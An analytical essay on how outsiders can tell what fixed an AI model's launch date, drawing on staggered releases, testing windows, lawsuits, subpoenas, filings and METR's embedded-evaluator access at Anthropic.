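Outside testers sometimes create a small part of this record. For example, METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 six days before the launch. When asked what METR had redacted from its public evaluation, Lucas Sato said the redactions included some of the context around that report. The redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions about the model, but they could matter to someone studying the launch who wants to know whether OpenAI changed anything in response to the report.

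### One model, several dates

Releasing the same model to different groups of customers on different dates is close to an experiment. Weak capabilities can't explain why some groups waited longer, so the cause has to be something that differs between the groups, such as safeguards, chips or software.

The order in which customers get access can help identify what delayed a release. Developers could use GPT-4.5 through the API on the first day, while ChatGPT's Plus subscribers had to wait. A shortage of chips explains this well, because Plus was a popular subscription and GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. The order would be odd for a company worried about misuse, since an API gives it less control over how people use the model. With GPT-5.3-Codex, paying ChatGPT customers got access first and most developers had to wait, which fits a concern about misuse better.

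A company's own staff often get a model before anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* charts how much code the company's staff write, and marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Internal access shows that the model was already useful for some real work, so poor capability is less likely to have caused the rest of the wait. It doesn't show that the model was ready to sell, because staff can tolerate faults that customers wouldn't, and serving them takes far fewer chips than serving the public.

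### Launches close to other events

Companies that launch often will sometimes share a date by chance. Suppose two developers each launch 12 models a year, on working days they choose at random. With about 250 working days to choose from, they have roughly a 45% chance of sharing at least one launch day ($1 - (1 - 12/250)^{12} \approx 0.45$). The true chance is probably higher, because companies tend to avoid Fridays and holidays. One shared date, like the one in February 2026, is therefore weak evidence that either company was responding to the other.

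When two launches come within minutes of each other, it is more likely that one company timed its release to the other's. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. But a company can respond that quickly only if its own model is almost ready, so a rival's launch better explains the last few days of a schedule than the last few months.

Financial events raise the same difficulty. The blog Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, and that the company's warnings about AI tend to come close to launches or fundraising. The blogger admits that he can't prove the timing was deliberate. Five such events in a year, with ten days on either side of each, would cover up to 105 days, or 29% of the year, so some launches would fall near one by chance. A message asking engineers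 to finish before the listing would be much better evidence that the listing influenced the launch date.

### Late models and shorter tests

A more promising method is to look at what happens when a finished model reaches the testers late. Unless the schedule had time to spare, the developer must either delay the launch or cut back the testing.

| What happens when the finished model is two weeks late | Most likely explanation |
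|---|---|
| The launch slips by two weeks, and testing takes as long as planned | The company protects its testing, which is on the critical path |
| The launch date holds, and testing loses two weeks | The company protects the date |
| The launch date holds, and testing takes as long as planned | Testing had at least two weeks of slack |

A single launch could fit one of these patterns by accident, but the same pattern across six or eight launches would be strong evidence of how a company sets its dates. Researchers could also check whether a change in testing time affected launch timing. OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing after GPT-4o. If it did so and later models still launched just as soon after post-training, the extra testing probably fitted into slack in the schedule.

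The comparison requires both the planned and the actual length of testing. The published figures for outside evaluators don't include how much time the developer originally planned to give them. A list of the tests for each launch would also help show whether a shorter testing period came from faster, automated testing or from less testing.

### Why the wait between training and launch isn't enough

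The time from the end of pretraining to launch is the simplest figure to calculate, but it doesn't show which phase set the date, because it covers every phase after pretraining. Two models could each launch 20 weeks after pretraining, one because its safeguards were late and the other because its chips were late. People often use this interval as a measure of caution, as they have with GPT-4, but it includes more than safety work.

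The time a model spends unreleased after training reveals little about which phase sets its launch date, as three of Anthropic's internal models show. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the training run for Model 2 ended in July 2026, Model 3's in August or September, and Model 4's in September or October. All three were unreleased when METR published its findings on 5 November, about 14 to 18 weeks after Model 2's training ended.

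Anthropic may have held back Model 2 because its misuse classifiers were unfinished, because the model was too expensive to serve, or because the company never meant to sell it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 four days after the report, but the codenames don't show whether it or any other later product came from one of these training runs.

Short intervals are just as ambiguous. A developer might launch a week after training ends because it tested checkpoints throughout training and needed only a week of further tests, or because it did hardly any testing at all.

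### What courts, legislators and investors can find out

Courts can order a company to produce documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a roughly 50-page memo he had written for some of the company's directors on Altman's conduct. A lawsuit can therefore uncover how a company's leaders dealt with one another. But Musk's case concerned OpenAI's structure and its founders' promises, so the launch schedule of any one model was at most a side issue.

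If a court did look at release decisions, it could settle whether the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft reviewed GPT-4 Turbo before the November conference. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist*, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model didn't need to go before the board. The company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, did not confirm this when she checked with him. The board's log and messages from those weeks would show whether the review took place. If it didn't, the board's approval can't have determined the launch date.

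Court records have serious limits as evidence about launches. Lawsuits can take years. Each side looks for documents that help its case, and the case may have little to do with the critical path. Judges also allow companies to keep commercially sensitive exhibits sealed, and a launch schedule could easily qualify.

Legislators could use similar powers. When five senators asked OpenAI about its safety practices in 2024, the company replied with general assurances. A subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence, would be harder to answer that way. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi endorses the proposal and wants legislators to read the full version of METR's report.

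Statements to investors carry legal weight but give little detail. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay to pretraining without a task-by-task schedule. Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic has to report to investors regularly, but it generally has to disclose only what would matter to them. It may not have to disclose a two-week safety delay to one model if its other models are selling well. Filings are therefore more likely to confirm a large delay than to show which task finished last.

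### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could collect records before a launch, when nobody yet knows how the company will want to explain the date. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving METR this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm.

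Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

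METR's review of Anthropic's research that autumn is the best precedent for examining a developer's internal records. The review began before the arrangement for embedded evaluators and was separate from it, according to a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, staff surveys and internal documents, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

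METR's review doesn't appear to have covered release decisions. The published summary of its data, which thezvi reproduces, includes no approval records or launch schedules. Anthropic redacted the detailed list, so METR may have seen some of these documents, but its questions were about the speed of research and it didn't particularly need them.

Several of METR's methods would still work for investigating a launch date. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most employees, to put it on the same timeline as public models. METR worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models itself. An investigator could do the same, because the question is about the order of events rather than what the model can do.

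METR also compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of less than two. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

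An evaluator could compare a public statement that safety testing delayed a model with the internal schedule and report whether the two agree. METR has done similar work on Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

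The review also shows how much evidence a company can remove before publication. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of information are missing. Anthropic also declined a few requests for data and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

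METR's view of what might limit Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. An evaluator who sees only part of a launch schedule could similarly misidentify the phase that set the launch date.

This is a particular problem for embedded evaluators, because their access may cover only the safety side of a launch. A risk assessment team would know when the tests ended and what they found, but to show that safety work set the date, an evaluator would also have to know when the chips, the product and the announcement were ready. Anthropic cites information about computing power as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. Evaluators also cannot see legally privileged material, which could include parts of a release decision on which the company took legal advice.

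Independence matters more for release decisions than for most technical questions, because the company has an interest in how outsiders explain a delay. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have given METR access to and free use of their models. The companies still choose their evaluators, who could hesitate to publish an embarrassing finding if they want to be invited back.

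The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publish assessments promptly. The interviews would be especially useful here because a tester could say whether managers had refused a request for more time. In November, Dario Amodei called for a law requiring evaluators with "employee-like access", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. A law could also let a public body choose the evaluators.

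To test a company's account of a launch, an evaluator needs only a few records: the planned launch date as of the day the final tests began, the dates on which safety approval and every other necessary task finished, and the reason staff gave at the time for each change of plan. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. A few dates would reveal almost nothing about how to train a model, so that reason for redaction would hardly apply, especially after the launch. The dates might reveal something about the company's supply of chips. If the company objected, the evaluator could withhold them and publish only which task finished last and whether safety work had moved the launch.
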